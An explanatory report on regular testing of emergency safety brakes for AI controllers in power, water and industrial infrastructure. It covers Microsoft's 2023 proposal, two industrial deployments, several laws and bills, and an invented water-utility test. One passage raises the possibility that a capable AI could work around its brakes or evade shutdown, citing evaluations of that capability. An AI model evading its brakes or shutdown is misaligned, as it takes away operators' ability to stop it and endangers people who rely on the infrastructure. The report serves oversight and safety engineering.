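# Regular testing of safety brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure, and how regulators could verify the tests

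## What is a safety brake on infrastructure AI, and where did the idea of testing it regularly come from?

A safety brake on infrastructure AI is an emergency control for an AI system that helps run a power grid, water network, transport system or industrial plant. It consists of the equipment, software and procedures that limit, disconnect or stop the AI and bring the physical process to a safe condition. Owners of lifts, trains and power stations have been testing comparable devices for decades. AI in infrastructure has no mature testing regime yet, so most of what is known about such tests comes from those industries.

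### Microsoft's proposal of 2023

The proposal to require such brakes by law and have operators test them regularly comes from Microsoft. Brad Smith (2023), the company's vice chair and president, made it the second of five recommendations to governments in *Governing AI*, a policy blueprint published that May. It was aimed at AI that controls the electricity grid, the water system, emergency services and city traffic.

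Smith introduced the idea with a story about elevators. In the 1850s the public thought Elisha Otis's elevators were too dangerous to ride in. At the 1854 World's Fair in New York, Otis had one hoisted above a crowd, then cut the cable, and a new safety brake caught the car at once. Smith also cited the circuit breakers that city codes require in buildings, the emergency brakes on school buses and the collision-avoidance systems on aircraft. By his account, people came to accept these machines because there was a second device in case the first one failed, and because somebody knew how to use it.

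The comparison with lifts is helpful up to a point. Otis tested his brake against the exact event it was built for, and everyone present could see the result. There is no agreed equivalent of cutting the cable for an AI system, which can go wrong in many ways, some as undramatic as a series of plausible but slightly wrong valve settings. A stopped lift is also safe, at least for a while, but stopping a water network harms the people who depend on it. And a single demonstration shows only that a brake worked that day, so it has to be tested again as parts wear and software changes.

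Smith did not want brakes on everything. He set aside low-risk uses inside infrastructure companies, such as office productivity tools and customer-service agents, and suggested four criteria as a starting point for discussion. A system would qualify if it takes decisions or actions that affect large networked systems, if it processes or directs physical inputs and outputs, if it operates autonomously or semi-autonomously, and if it poses a significant risk of large-scale harm. He joined the four with an "and", so a system would have to meet all of them. Governments would then take four steps:

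1. Define the class of high-risk AI systems that need a brake.
2. Require developers to build brakes in by design, at more than one level. Every such system should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate if it behaves in an unintended way.
3. Ensure that operators test and monitor these systems, so that the systems remain within human control.
4. Allow these systems to run only in licensed AI infrastructure, meaning data centres whose owners have built in a second, separate point of intervention in case the brake in the application itself fails.

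Microsoft sells data-centre services, so the fourth step affects its own business. Smith wrote that a utility could also build its own facility and qualify for a licence.

The testing duty is in the third step, and Smith left most of its details open. In his summary, the government would ensure that operators test high-risk systems "regularly", which could mean weekly or every five years. In the fuller passage, he calls for rigorous testing of the system and each of its components in the setting where the operator plans to use it, but gives no interval. He wanted it to be provable that humans can remain in control at all times, but he did not say how quickly the brake must act or what failure rate would be too high. He expected "close and regular coordination" between the operator, the provider of the AI infrastructure and the regulator. Under that wording, any of the three could run the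 test, and none of them has to watch it or read the records.

Four months later, Smith (2023) went a little further in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. He wrote that the companies deploying such systems should "periodically test" them and should be accountable for proving that they can operate the brakes that developers have built in. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, who would have to show both that a brake exists and that someone on site can work it. The testimony still did not specify how often to test, what counts as a pass or who would check. No single interval or pass mark would suit both traffic lights and a chemical plant, and Smith acknowledged that the details needed more thought.

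Smith also anticipated the objection that a sufficiently capable AI system might work around its brakes, or predict how people will respond and plan for it. He answered in the blueprint that the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that tested AI models for dangerous capabilities, had examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and found them not capable enough to evade human oversight or become hard to shut down. He presented this as a finding about the models of the day and called for the evaluations to continue. The assurance is now out of date because models have become far more capable since 2023. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) reports that prominent laboratories have called for slower development on safety grounds.

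### The basic terms

*Critical infrastructure* means systems, such as a town's water supply, whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the infrastructure and uses the AI, which another firm may have built. The *control-room staff* are the people on shift.

An *AI controller* is an AI system whose outputs change a physical process, either directly or after brief human approval. A thermostat that learns a household's habits from past data and runs the boiler accordingly is a small example, but a weather app doesn't qualify because it only provides forecasts. The *safety brake* is everything that limits, disconnects or stops the AI controller and brings the process to a safe state. A simple safety brake is the cord on a treadmill that connects the runner's clothing to a key. If the runner falls, the cord pulls out the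 key and the belt stops. The definition includes procedures as well as equipment and software because a brake can depend on what people do, as the cord only works if the runner clips it on.

A *safe state* is a condition in which the process can remain without causing serious harm. Switching the process off often does not put it in a safe state. For example, a car with engine trouble on a motorway is reasonably safe on the hard shoulder but in great danger if it stops in the middle lane. The *fallback controller* is whatever runs the process after the AI controller disengages, whether a simpler automatic control or the staff. When a car's cruise control switches off, the fallback controller is the driver.

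A smoke alarm illustrates the terms used in testing. A *demand* is an occasion when the safety device has to work, which for a smoke alarm is a fire. A *hidden failure* is a fault, such as a dead sensor, that has no visible effect until a test or a demand exposes it. A *proof test* is a periodic test meant to find hidden failures, such as pressing the alarm's button once a month. The *probability of failure on demand*, or PFD, is the chance that the device does not work when needed. If one alarm in a hundred would stay silent in a fire, the PFD is 0.01.

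*Test coverage* is the share of possible hidden failures that a test would find. Pressing a smoke alarm's test button may show that the battery and sounder work, but not that smoke can still get into the casing. If the alarm could have ten different hidden faults and the button would reveal seven of them, the coverage is 70 per cent, and repeating the test will not find the other three. A *seeded fault* is a known fault introduced on purpose to see whether a test detects it, as when a landlord takes out a battery to see whether the caretaker's monthly round catches it. An *independent verifier* is a body separate from both the operator and the AI supplier that checks or carries out the tests. For the smoke alarm, this could be a fire inspector who works for neither the landlord nor the manufacturer.

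### Advice, control within limits, and control alone

The kind of brake a system needs depends on how much it does without people. Some AI only advises. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is working with Amazon's cloud-computing arm on tools that, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*, could help control-room staff decide how best to shut off power during a wildfire or keep it flowing in a hurricane. The obvious brake on such tools is that staff can ignore them. That works as long as staff form their own view of each proposal. Once they approve proposals in a few seconds, because there are many and the last thousand were fine, they are barely checking them. The definition of an AI controller therefore includes systems that act after brief approval.

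Other AI acts on its own within limits people have set. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes software for commercial and industrial buildings that works like cruise control, automatically adjusting heating and cooling to hold the temperature with less energy. The limits are part of the brake in such a system, so a test would have to show both that the equipment rejects commands outside the permitted range and that staff can switch the AI off.

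An AI that acts alone would choose its actions without outside limits or human approval, so the brake would rely entirely on disconnection and the fallback controller. Neither of the industrial controllers described below acts alone in this sense. Smith's criteria cover autonomous and semi-autonomous operation, which includes both AI that acts alone and AI that acts within limits. It is unclear whether they cover AI that gives advice for a person to approve quickly.

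Public debate also uses similar words for the power to shut down a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) for everyone who uses it. WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) quotes New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, on "the specter of needing a kill switch" and also reports the state's new rules for frontier developers. A plant's operator uses a safety brake to cut off one AI controller and switch to a fallback controller on the same site. A frontier shutdown would be carried out by a developer or a government and would affect every customer at once. If several utilities had built their AI controllers on that model, they would all need their brakes to work in the same minute. Showing that the developer can switch off its model therefore doesn't show that a waterworks can keep running without it. Smith's licensed data centres fall somewhere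 between the two, since they would give someone outside the plant a second way to stop the AI that runs it.

### Two AI controllers and their brakes

Google's data-centre cooling is an early and fairly well described case. In 2016, Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that managers at first decided whether to act on each recommendation, but Google later gave the algorithm control. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported that staff had asked for something like this because carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort and supervision.

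Every five minutes, the controller took readings from thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It then selected the actions that would use the least energy within a set of safety constraints and sent them from the cloud to the data centre. The local control system there checked them against its own constraints before carrying them out.

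Gamble and Gao listed eight safety mechanisms, which include counterparts to most of the terms above. Software continuously monitored the AI for constraint violations and, if it found one, automatically switched from AI control to a "neutral state". Staff could leave AI mode at any time, and their commands overrode the AI's. Ordinary on-site rules then took over as the fallback controller, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes in cooling. The system also discarded any action in which it had low confidence.

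Google gave up some energy savings for reliability by keeping the controller to a narrower operating range than it could have used, though savings still reached about 30 per cent after nine months. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the range as the technology matured. This matters for testing the brake, because a failover that works smoothly from a narrow range may not do so from a wide one. Their account lists design features but gives no figures on how often anyone exercised the failover or how it performed.

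The second case is a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Yokogawa (2023), a maker of industrial control systems, announced that ENEOS Materials, a producer of synthetic rubber, had formally adopted Yokogawa's AI to control a distillation column directly. The two companies called this a world first for reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. Weather kept disturbing the process, so the plant's conventional automation had never set two valves well, and staff adjusted them by hand.

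A later company account, Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, describes how the AI moved from simulation to control. The developers first trained it on a simulator. Staff then entered its proposed valve settings into the control system by hand. Next, the AI took direct control for 35 days in January and February 2022 and, after a maintenance shutdown, for most of a year. The companies reported that operation was stable throughout and used 40 per cent less steam than under manual control. The AI is now in routine use and holds the liquid level within about 5 per cent of its target.

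The Yokkaichi plant has safety instrumentation, and a member of the production team described the brake by saying that if things go wrong "we can simply stop the AI" and return to the normal control system. But that system could not run those two valves automatically, which is why the plant brought in the AI. Without the AI, staff have to adjust the valves by hand, so the fallback depends on how well practised they are at a job they no longer do every day.

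According to the same account, staff on shift phoned a member of the team several times during the 35-day trial to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They evidently could stop it but were unsure whether they were allowed to. A test that only checked whether the stop command worked would have missed this uncertainty.

Both accounts come from companies with a product or a success to promote, and one interviewee put the AI's reliability at "100%". A year of smooth running is decent evidence that the controller works in ordinary conditions, but it is hardly evidence that the brake works, because as far as outsiders can tell, the brake was never needed. The accounts are also hard to reconcile. According to the 2023 announcement, the same AI model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a routine shutdown, but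 the later account describes a new version starting up after the shutdown of early 2022. They may refer to different shutdowns. An independent verifier would want to know which version was running, since a test of the brake on one version of a controller does not automatically hold for the next.

### How far AI controls infrastructure in 2026

In his 2023 testimony Smith said that "relatively few" AI systems then had the kind of control over critical systems that would call for a brake. Three years later there still seems to be no public count of such systems. In a December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, Pendleton and his co-authors described AI as rapidly becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They expect people to have fewer chances to intervene in real time as AI displaces human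 labour. They compare the moment to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which created a security problem they are still struggling with.

Surveys of the electricity sector give a more modest picture of what the AI does. In April 2026 the consultancy Deloitte questioned executives at 60 investor-owned US utilities. According to T&D World's *Deloitte*, a trade-press summary of the results, all 60 utilities were piloting or deploying traditional AI, 42 per cent "physical AI" and 38 per cent "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Those percentages combine trials with working systems, and "physical AI" can mean an inspection drone or a controller. The most mature uses were inspecting equipment, monitoring its condition, detecting faults early and managing outages, and in most of this work the AI only gives advice.

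National Grid Partners' *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* (2026), from the investment arm of the utility company National Grid, found that 78 per cent of innovation leaders at US utilities were using at least one AI application to handle grid connection requests, which is planning rather than control. It also found that 84 per cent of their organisations need more than a year to move from pilot to full use, up from 66 per cent in 2024. Work at US national laboratories is at a similar stage. MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026) describes an Argonne National Laboratory model that calculates possible states of a power grid very quickly but has so far been used only in demonstration projects.

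There are signs that AI is starting to control equipment more directly. RAND reports that grid companies have begun using AI to isolate faults as well as monitor lines. Isolating a fault is a physical action, but RAND does not say whether a person approves it. National Grid Partners describes a British pilot in which software from Emerald AI, a company in which it has invested, cut a data centre's power use by more than a third in under a minute during simulated strain on the grid. That leaves little time for a person to consider each step.

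RAND's researchers also describe two risks that matter for brakes. First, an AI system may make erratic decisions in a natural disaster or other emergency that its training data barely covered, when staff also have the least attention to spare for taking over. Second, in thousands of simulations of a working grid, overall performance began to slip as more grid companies used AI, because the companies without it struggled to interpret the others' unexpected moves. No operator would find that problem by testing the brake at its own site. So far it has been reported only in simulations, not on a real grid.

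Regulators have begun to ask how utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their AI twice a year. Officials told WXXI News that this was one of the first efforts of its kind in the country (*New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). In October, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and the state's consumer counsel petitioned the utility regulator for a similar review. Tong's office knows that utilities there use AI, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026), but the extent is not public. In the petition, they ask how much human oversight each system has, which would help to distinguish AI that controls infrastructure from AI that only gives advice.

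New York's order is broader. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that electric, gas and water utilities had 60 days to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, along with their AI policies and procedures. The order defines an AI system as any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" towards human-defined objectives. An outage forecast and a controller that opens a valve would both appear in the inventory, so the commission would have to ask separately which entries need a brake.

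## What do existing laws and bills require operators to test?

Several legislatures have considered rules for AI that runs infrastructure. Most of these rules address whether someone can stop the AI, but few require any check that the stop works. No law in the table below requires operators to test a safety brake at regular intervals. The first version of a Montana bill came closest by requiring a yearly test of fallback plans, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

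| Measure | Who it binds | Control required | Testing and interval | Who checks | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI suppliers and, more lightly, operators | A "stop" button or similar procedure | Supplier tests before sale; no fixed interval afterwards | Supplier assesses itself; authorities can investigate | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force, but these duties start on 2 December 2027 |
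| Montana SB 212, as introduced | Operators | Ability to disable the AI and return to human control | Yearly review and test of a policy that includes a fallback | Nobody named | None stated | Amended before passage |
| Montana SB 212, as enacted | Operators | A risk management policy | None | Nobody named | None stated | Law since 2025 |
| California SB 833 | State agencies in charge of critical infrastructure | Human monitoring and approval of the AI's actions | Yearly assessment of the AI; no test of a brake | The agency's own oversight staff | None stated | Passed the state Senate in 2025; not law by the end of that year |
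| UK new clause 11 | Operators of essential services, some digital and IT service firms, critical suppliers | None specific to AI | Periodic tests of network and information systems | Regulator, on request | None in the clause | Never put to a vote |
| UK new clause 12 | Data-centre operators | Equipment and channels for carrying out a government shutdown order | "Regular" emergency exercises | Left to later regulations | Criminal offence | Never put to a vote |
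| UK bill, power of direction | Regulated organisations | Obedience to a government order, for instance to isolate an AI model | None | Regulators and inspectors | Financial penalty | In committee in the House of Lords in September 2026 |
| US AI Kill Switch Act and AI Emergency Button Act | Developers of large models | None on operators | None for operators | No check on operators | None on operators | Federal bills |

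### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III, these include AI intended as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Whether the Act covers an AI controller depends on the meaning of "safety component". Article 3 defines this as a component that has a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. An AI that runs pumps and could burst a water main seems to fit the second part of the definition. But recital 55, an explanatory note that guides how courts read the Act, describes safety components in infrastructure as systems that protect it directly and are *not* necessary for it to function. Its examples are water pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud-computing centres. On that reading,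 an AI that sets water pressure may not count as high-risk, even though it needs a brake more than the monitoring systems that do.

The two controllers described earlier show how uneven the coverage would be. Google's cooling system runs in data centres, which can be critical digital infrastructure, but it is arguable whether the system is a safety component. A controller like the one on the Yokkaichi distillation column would not be on the Annex III list if it ran in Europe, because the list covers utilities and roads but not chemical plants. Product-safety law might still cover it. A supplier can also conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human decision, but the supplier must document its reasons and register the system. Many of the advisory tools that utilities now use could leave the high-risk class this way.

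For systems that do count, Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. Staff must be able to override the AI's output and halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. This is close to a safety brake, but "system" here means the AI system, which can halt safely and still leave the water network it was running in an unsafe state. Article 15 lets suppliers achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, but it doesn't specifically require a fallback controller.

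Article 9 requires a supplier to test a high-risk system before selling it or putting it into service, against measures and thresholds set in advance. The supplier must also keep dated and signed test reports. These requirements are more precise than anything in Microsoft's blueprint, but they cover testing of the product, which the supplier may do far from the plant where it will be used. The supplier must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If an AI keeps learning in use, changes that the supplier planned for and described in the first assessment don't count as substantial, so a controller could drift some way from the tested version without anyone having to test it again.

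For critical infrastructure, the supplier carries out its own conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements, so no one outside the supplier has to look at the results first. Outside assessors are involved with some biometric systems and with AI in certain products that already need an outside assessment, such as lifts. An AI safety component in a lift may therefore need an independent assessor, while one in a city's electricity supply does not.

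Operators have lighter duties than suppliers. Under Article 26 they must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The requirement for authority is useful because the Yokkaichi plant would have had to decide beforehand whether staff on shift were allowed to stop the AI.

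A regular test could still become compulsory indirectly. Article 13 requires the supplier's instructions to cover any maintenance the system needs and how often, and Article 26 makes those instructions binding on the operator. If the instructions told staff to operate the stop function every three months, the operator would have to do so, but it would have no such duty if the supplier left the test out. Suppliers may prefer to leave it out, since customers will see interrupting the AI four times a year as a drawback of the product.

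The market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act mostly act after a system is on sale. They can demand a supplier's documentation and data, and can get the source code if they need it and other checks have proved insufficient. If they find that a system presents a risk, they can order the supplier to correct or withdraw it. An operator who has reason to think that a system presents a risk must tell the supplier and the authority and stop using it. This duty would probably apply if an operator pressed the stop button and nothing happened, but an operator who never tries the brake would have no reason to suspect a fault. The other main source of information is the duty to report serious incidents, under which suppliers have at most two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These reports come too late to reveal a faulty brake before it is needed.

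None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July postponed the high-risk duties, and those for the uses in Annex III now begin on 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. A private utility that installs an AI controller in 2026 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore run it for years without the Act applying to its stop function.

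### Montana and California

Montana's SB 212 mainly protects a "right to compute" by limiting how far the state may restrict people's private ownership and use of computing resources. Its sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, also included a section on AI that controls critical infrastructure, and that section changed considerably in the legislature.

As introduced, the bill required an operator to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. The operator had to consider what disruption a full shutdown might cause. It also had to review and test its risk management policy every year, including a fallback and a plan for operating without the AI. These requirements cover what this report calls the brake, the safe state and the fallback controller, and they set a test interval. But the draft did not define a reasonable time or require a regulator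 to see the test results. The yearly test was also of a policy, so an operator might satisfy it with a discussion around a table.

The enacted version keeps only the policy requirement. After deploying the system, an operator must develop a reasonable policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the AI risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. A plan that the operator has already prepared under federal requirements also counts. The operator can therefore answer any question from an inspector by handing over a document, whereas under the first version an inspector could have asked staff to take back control of the plant from the AI and timed them.

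California's SB 833, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would instead have required state agencies that use AI to run critical infrastructure to have a person monitor it in real time and, with some exceptions, approve each action before the AI carried it out. The person's refusal would have served as the brake. At the Google controller's pace of one round of actions every five minutes, staff would have had 288 rounds a day to approve, and approval could easily have become a formality. The bill included training for the human overseers and a yearly assessment of the AI systems, but no trial of disconnecting one. The state Senate passed the bill in 2025, but it did not become law that year.

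### The UK bill and its two lost clauses

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018. These cybersecurity rules already apply to operators in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, as a minister reminded the House of Lords in a July 2026 debate carried by Westminster Brief. They cover the computer systems behind essential services, whether or not those systems contain AI. Two proposed amendments would have added regular testing to the bill, and Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the full text of both.

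New clause 11, from the Liberal Democrats, would have required operators of essential services and some of their suppliers to test the security and resilience of the systems they rely on. They would have had to record the results and any repairs "required or taken", and give these records to the regulator on request. Because the records would have included required repairs as well as completed ones, a regulator could have seen faults that an operator had found but not fixed. The clause didn't mention AI, but an AI controller is part of the systems a utility relies on, and the utility's resilience depends partly on whether it can cope without the controller.

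However, the operator would have had a lot of discretion. Testing had to be proportionate to the business and take place at intervals appropriate to the risks "identified by the body", meaning the operator. An operator that had not identified its AI controller as a risk would have had no reason to test the brake. The regulator would have seen results only if it knew to ask, and nobody independent had to carry out or watch the tests. The flexible wording did avoid imposing one interval on very different organisations.

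Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed new clause 12, which dealt with AI directly. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists eleven other MPs as sponsors, including Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru member and an independent. Computer Weekly called the proposal a "kill switch" and reported that Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, also backed it.

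Under the clause, ministers could have taken powers, through regulations, to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, in an emergency. The powers would have covered emergencies in which a network or information system was compromised, the AI contributed, and there was a catastrophic risk such as large-scale disruption of essential services. The regulations would also have had to require data-centre operators to have the technical equipment to obey such an order, keep secure channels for receiving it, and hold regular exercises to show that they could receive it safely and carry it out. After a shutdown, operators would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before starting up again. Failure to meet these requirements would have been a criminal offence.

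This measure has the clearest duty in the table to rehearse a shutdown, though it again does not specify how often "regular" means. The rehearsal would have taken place at the data centre. If a water company's AI controller ran there, the exercise could show that the minister's message arrived and that the right servers shut down. It would not necessarily show whether the company's pumps then switched smoothly to a fallback controller, because the clause did not require the water company to take part.

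The House of Commons debated both clauses on 16 June 2026. Victoria Collins, for the Liberal Democrats, argued that a law is only as good as its enforcement and presented regular testing as one of several measures that would make the bill fit for the long term. Kanishka Narayan, the minister in charge of the bill, replied to Sobel that the bill already gave the government what it needed. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates, he said that if a compromised system creates a risk to national security, the government can direct a regulated organisation, which could mean ordering it to "cease using and isolate an AI model". He called this power a backstop and defended the bill as deliberately neutral about technology, with a focus on weak points in essential services rather than particular components.

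Neither clause came to a vote. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the House voted on only three amendments, which concerned digital sovereignty, a register of hostile foreign powers and the right to a fair trial. The bill passed its final Commons stage later that day without either clause.

Narayan's answer covers the shutdown order but not the preparation for it. A minister can order a water company to isolate an AI model, but the company may not know until then whether it can. New clause 12 would at least have made data centres practise for a shutdown. The power he describes also requires a threat to national security, and a faulty controller at one waterworks could cut off a town's water without posing one.

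The bill does let regulators find out more. The Commons accepted government amendments, also in Hansard, that allow regulators to demand information to assess the resilience of the systems an operator relies on and to check how it has implemented its security measures. A regulator could use this power to ask a utility for the results of its brake tests. If the utility has never run any, it can reply that it has no results, and the regulator then has to base its case on the operator's general duty to manage risk.

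In the Lords, the government has since proposed to widen its powers of direction. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), published on 4 September and covering the bill from clause 37 onwards, includes powers for ministers to order an organisation to remove, disable or modify a particular vendor's product if it creates a risk to national security. Inspectors could check that the organisation had complied. An AI controller bought from an outside firm could presumably be such a product. The checks would follow an order, and the list contains no duty to practise carrying one out beforehand.

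Other amendments on the same list concern who would check the tests. Baroness Ludford and Lord Arbuthnot proposed that boards should periodically satisfy themselves that suitable security measures are in place, which would give directors a reason to ask for test results but would not oblige them to. Lord Clement-Jones proposed inspection and enforcement powers for the AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates advanced AI models. He also proposed that organisations certified under recognised cybersecurity standards be presumed to meet the corresponding duties unless a regulator had grounds to think otherwise. One of the standards he named, ISO/IEC 27001, covers how an organisation manages information security, so a company could be certified without ever having disconnected its AI controller.

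### The US federal bills

The AI Kill Switch Act and the AI Emergency Button Act would bind developers of large general-purpose models, not operators of infrastructure, though they sound like the closest match to Microsoft's proposal. They would not cover a purpose-built controller like the one at Yokkaichi. Even if a utility built its controller on a large model, neither bill would require it to show that it could manage after the model was shut down.

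### Does a duty to have a brake include a duty to prove that it works?

These gaps matter even though a law that requires a brake gives operators a reason to test it, since a broken brake would violate the law. Under the EU Act, the duty to have a stop function also carries some duty of proof. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a supplier must demonstrate that its system meets the requirements if an authority makes a reasoned request. But the supplier only has to show that the product meets the requirements, not that the button in a particular control room still works three years later.

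In the other measures, having a brake and testing it are evidently separate duties. Montana's first version put the ability to disable the AI in one provision and the yearly test in another. Sobel's clause listed the shutdown equipment and the exercises as separate requirements. The testing requirements would have been unnecessary if a duty to have a brake already included a duty to test it.

Older safety law also separates the duty to provide a safeguard from the duty to check it. In England, a landlord must fit smoke alarms and make sure they work on the day a tenancy begins. Like the EU's test before sale, this catches an alarm that doesn't work at the start but misses one that fails later. British rules on lifting equipment go further by requiring repeated checks. An employer must provide a lift strong enough for its load and, if it carries people, have a competent person examine it at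 least every six months, unless an examination scheme sets other intervals. AI law could follow the same structure, but it would be harder to specify what to examine. A lift examiner knows which cables and catches to look at, but nobody has yet agreed on an equivalent list for an AI controller.

General safety law offers the best argument that operators must already test their brakes, even without a law about AI. The UK's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to maintain their plant so that it is safe, so far as is reasonably practicable. An inspector could argue that maintaining a brake includes testing it. In a prosecution, section 40 of the Act requires the employer to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, and an operator that had never tried its brake would struggle to prove that. But prosecutions usually follow accidents, so in most cases an operator would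 have to justify its missing tests only after the brake had failed.

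## What would a complete test of the brake have to include?

A complete test has to check that somebody notices when the AI controller is misbehaving and decides to stop it, that the stop command reaches the right equipment, and that something else can then run the process. Pressing a stop button and seeing a light that reads "AI off" tests only a small part of this sequence.

An invented example shows what that involves, though a real utility's engineers would have to work out their own figures. Suppose a water utility supplies a town from a hilltop reservoir that holds 6,000 cubic metres. Pumps fill the reservoir, and gravity carries the water down to most homes. One district is too high for gravity to supply, so it depends directly on booster pumps.

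An AI controller in a distant data centre sends new pump speeds and valve positions every minute, mainly to save electricity. The local controller, a small industrial computer at the pumping station, carries them out. It still has the simple rules the utility used before it bought the AI: start a pump when the reservoir drops below 60 per cent, stop it at 90 per cent, and keep the high district at a pressure of 4 bar. These rules are the fallback controller. The network is in a safe state when pressure in the high district is between 2 and 6 bar and the reservoir is at least 20 per cent full, which leaves enough water for firefighting.

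A pressure sensor in the high district sticks at 5 bar. The AI controller keeps slowing the booster pumps because the reading is too high, and the real pressure falls. The engineers have calculated that in such a case it will drop below 2 bar after ten minutes. The criteria below fit within that time.

| Link | Pass criterion (invented) |
|---|---|
| Detect the problem | An alarm sounds within 2 minutes of the fault |
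| Decide to intervene | Staff or an automatic rule order a stop within 3 minutes of the alarm |
| Send the command | It reaches the pumping station within 5 seconds, even with the AI's network unplugged |
| Disconnect the AI controller | The local controller shuts the AI out within 5 seconds and accepts no further commands from it |
| Transfer to the fallback controller | The fallback runs every pump and valve within 1 minute, and pressure never jumps by more than 1 bar |
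| Reach the safe state | A separate gauge shows a steady 2 to 6 bar in the high district within another 3 minutes |
| Hold it | Pressure stays in that range and the reservoir above 20 per cent for 24 hours |
| Restore service | No AI command takes effect until staff have checked an hour of its proposals and two people have approved its return |

The first six limits add up to 9 minutes and 10 seconds, leaving 50 seconds to spare. If staff take four minutes to decide instead of three, the utility misses the deadline even when all its equipment works.

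### Noticing the problem and deciding to act

To test detection, an engineer freezes the sensor's signal at a time the control room doesn't know in advance. A scheduled press of the stop button doesn't test detection, because the person pressing it already knows when to act. It would therefore fail to reveal that an alarm relies on the same sensor as the AI. If that sensor stuck at 5 bar, the alarm would stay silent even as the taps ran dry. A second gauge with its own wiring would catch the fault.

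A part shared by the AI and its brake can make the brake much less reliable. Suppose the button and everything behind it fail once in a hundred times, but one in five dangerous AI faults starts with a sensor that the alarm also relies on. The brake then fails in all of those cases and in 1 per cent of the others. Its probability of failure on demand is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208, or about 21 per cent. Pressing the button every month would give an estimate of only 1 per cent, because it doesn't test the sensor.

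In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, published voluntary principles for AI in operational technology, the computer systems that run physical equipment. Agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK also took part. The agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before staff notice. They suggest using safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to prompt staff to step in.

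The agencies also tell operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's output falls below a safety standard. The water utility could have its local controller order the stop automatically whenever the separate gauge drops below 2.5 bar. That would take seconds instead of minutes, but it works only for problems that somebody foresaw and expressed as a number, so staff would still have to judge the rest.

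The test of this link should look for hesitation. A phone call like the ones at Yokkaichi, to ask permission to stop the AI, could easily use up the three minutes. One remedy is to make stopping the default. According to an opinion article in Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is to pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The same rule would suit the waterworks with a much shorter limit, since the high district can wait only 10 minutes. The next section covers whether staff can then run the process themselves.

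### Shutting the AI out

A stop command that travels over the same network as the AI's commands may never arrive, because a failure of that network may be the reason for the stop. In the example, the tester unplugs the AI's network before anyone presses the button, and the stop signal must still reach the pumping station over a separate wire. A test with the network working would not show whether the stop signal depends on it.

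A safer design needs no stop message. The local controller expects a short "all is well" signal every few seconds and switches to the fallback controller when the signal stops. Elisha Otis's elevator brake used the same principle. Tension in the rope held the catches back, so cutting the rope released them. The drawback is that even a brief network fault disconnects the AI. Staff who get tired of this may lengthen the permitted gap from ten seconds to ten minutes, so a test should check the current setting as well as the original design.

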